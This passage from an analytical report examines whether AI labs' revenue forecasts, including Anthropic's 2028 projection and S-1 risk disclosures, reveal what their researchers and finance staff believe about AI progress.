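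Clark made his prediction as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The following month, he and Marina Favaro wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and they urged an industry-wide pause in AI development (Fortune (2026)). Investors might like the coding figure but be alarmed by the call for a pause, so it isn't obvious that Clark and Favaro were trying to raise the share price.

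His prediction is also compatible with Anthropic's projection of about $195 billion for 2028. If an AI model trained its successor in December 2028, the successor would add almost nothing to that year's sales. Anthropic's forecast for 2030 would be a much better test, because sales of the new model would have had time to grow by then.

### Researchers and finance staff

A lab's staff may disagree widely about what AI will be able to do, although this report has so far treated insiders as sharing one belief. Finance staff usually build a revenue forecast from current sales, prices, signed contracts and growth rates that fall over time. They have to defend each assumption to lenders and auditors. Researchers see unreleased models and know how fast they are improving, but they may know very little about how long a bank takes to approve new software.

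Suppose a lab's head of research puts the chance of AI doing most office work by 2030 at 70%, and its finance chief puts it at 20%. The finance chief forecasts revenue of $280 billion. The chief executive asks her to assume faster growth in the last two years of the forecast, and the lab shows investors $350 billion. An outsider can't work out either probability from that figure.

Researchers and finance chiefs also arrive with different expectations. Many researchers join a lab because they think AI will change the world, while finance chiefs tend to come from more ordinary businesses. Sarah Friar, for example, ran finance at the payments company Square before joining OpenAI. One person can hold both kinds of belief, as Amodei did when he told Patel he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay.

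Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Lawyers encourage companies to disclose every serious risk, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely anyone at the company thinks such outcomes are.

Mowshowitz identifies a more revealing passage. He reads "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Researchers might expect that to happen over the next two years. A finance team could agree that it is the plan and still leave it out of the 2028 forecast, because nobody knows what customers would pay for the result.

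A revenue target is more likely to reflect the views of whoever approved it than those of the company's researchers. An outsider who wants to know what researchers expect would do better to look for their dated predictions, and to check whether they have staked money on any of them. When Anthropic set its best case in January 2026, some of its engineers may already have expected programmers to buy far more of the new model than it assumed. If they did, their view had little effect on the forecast.
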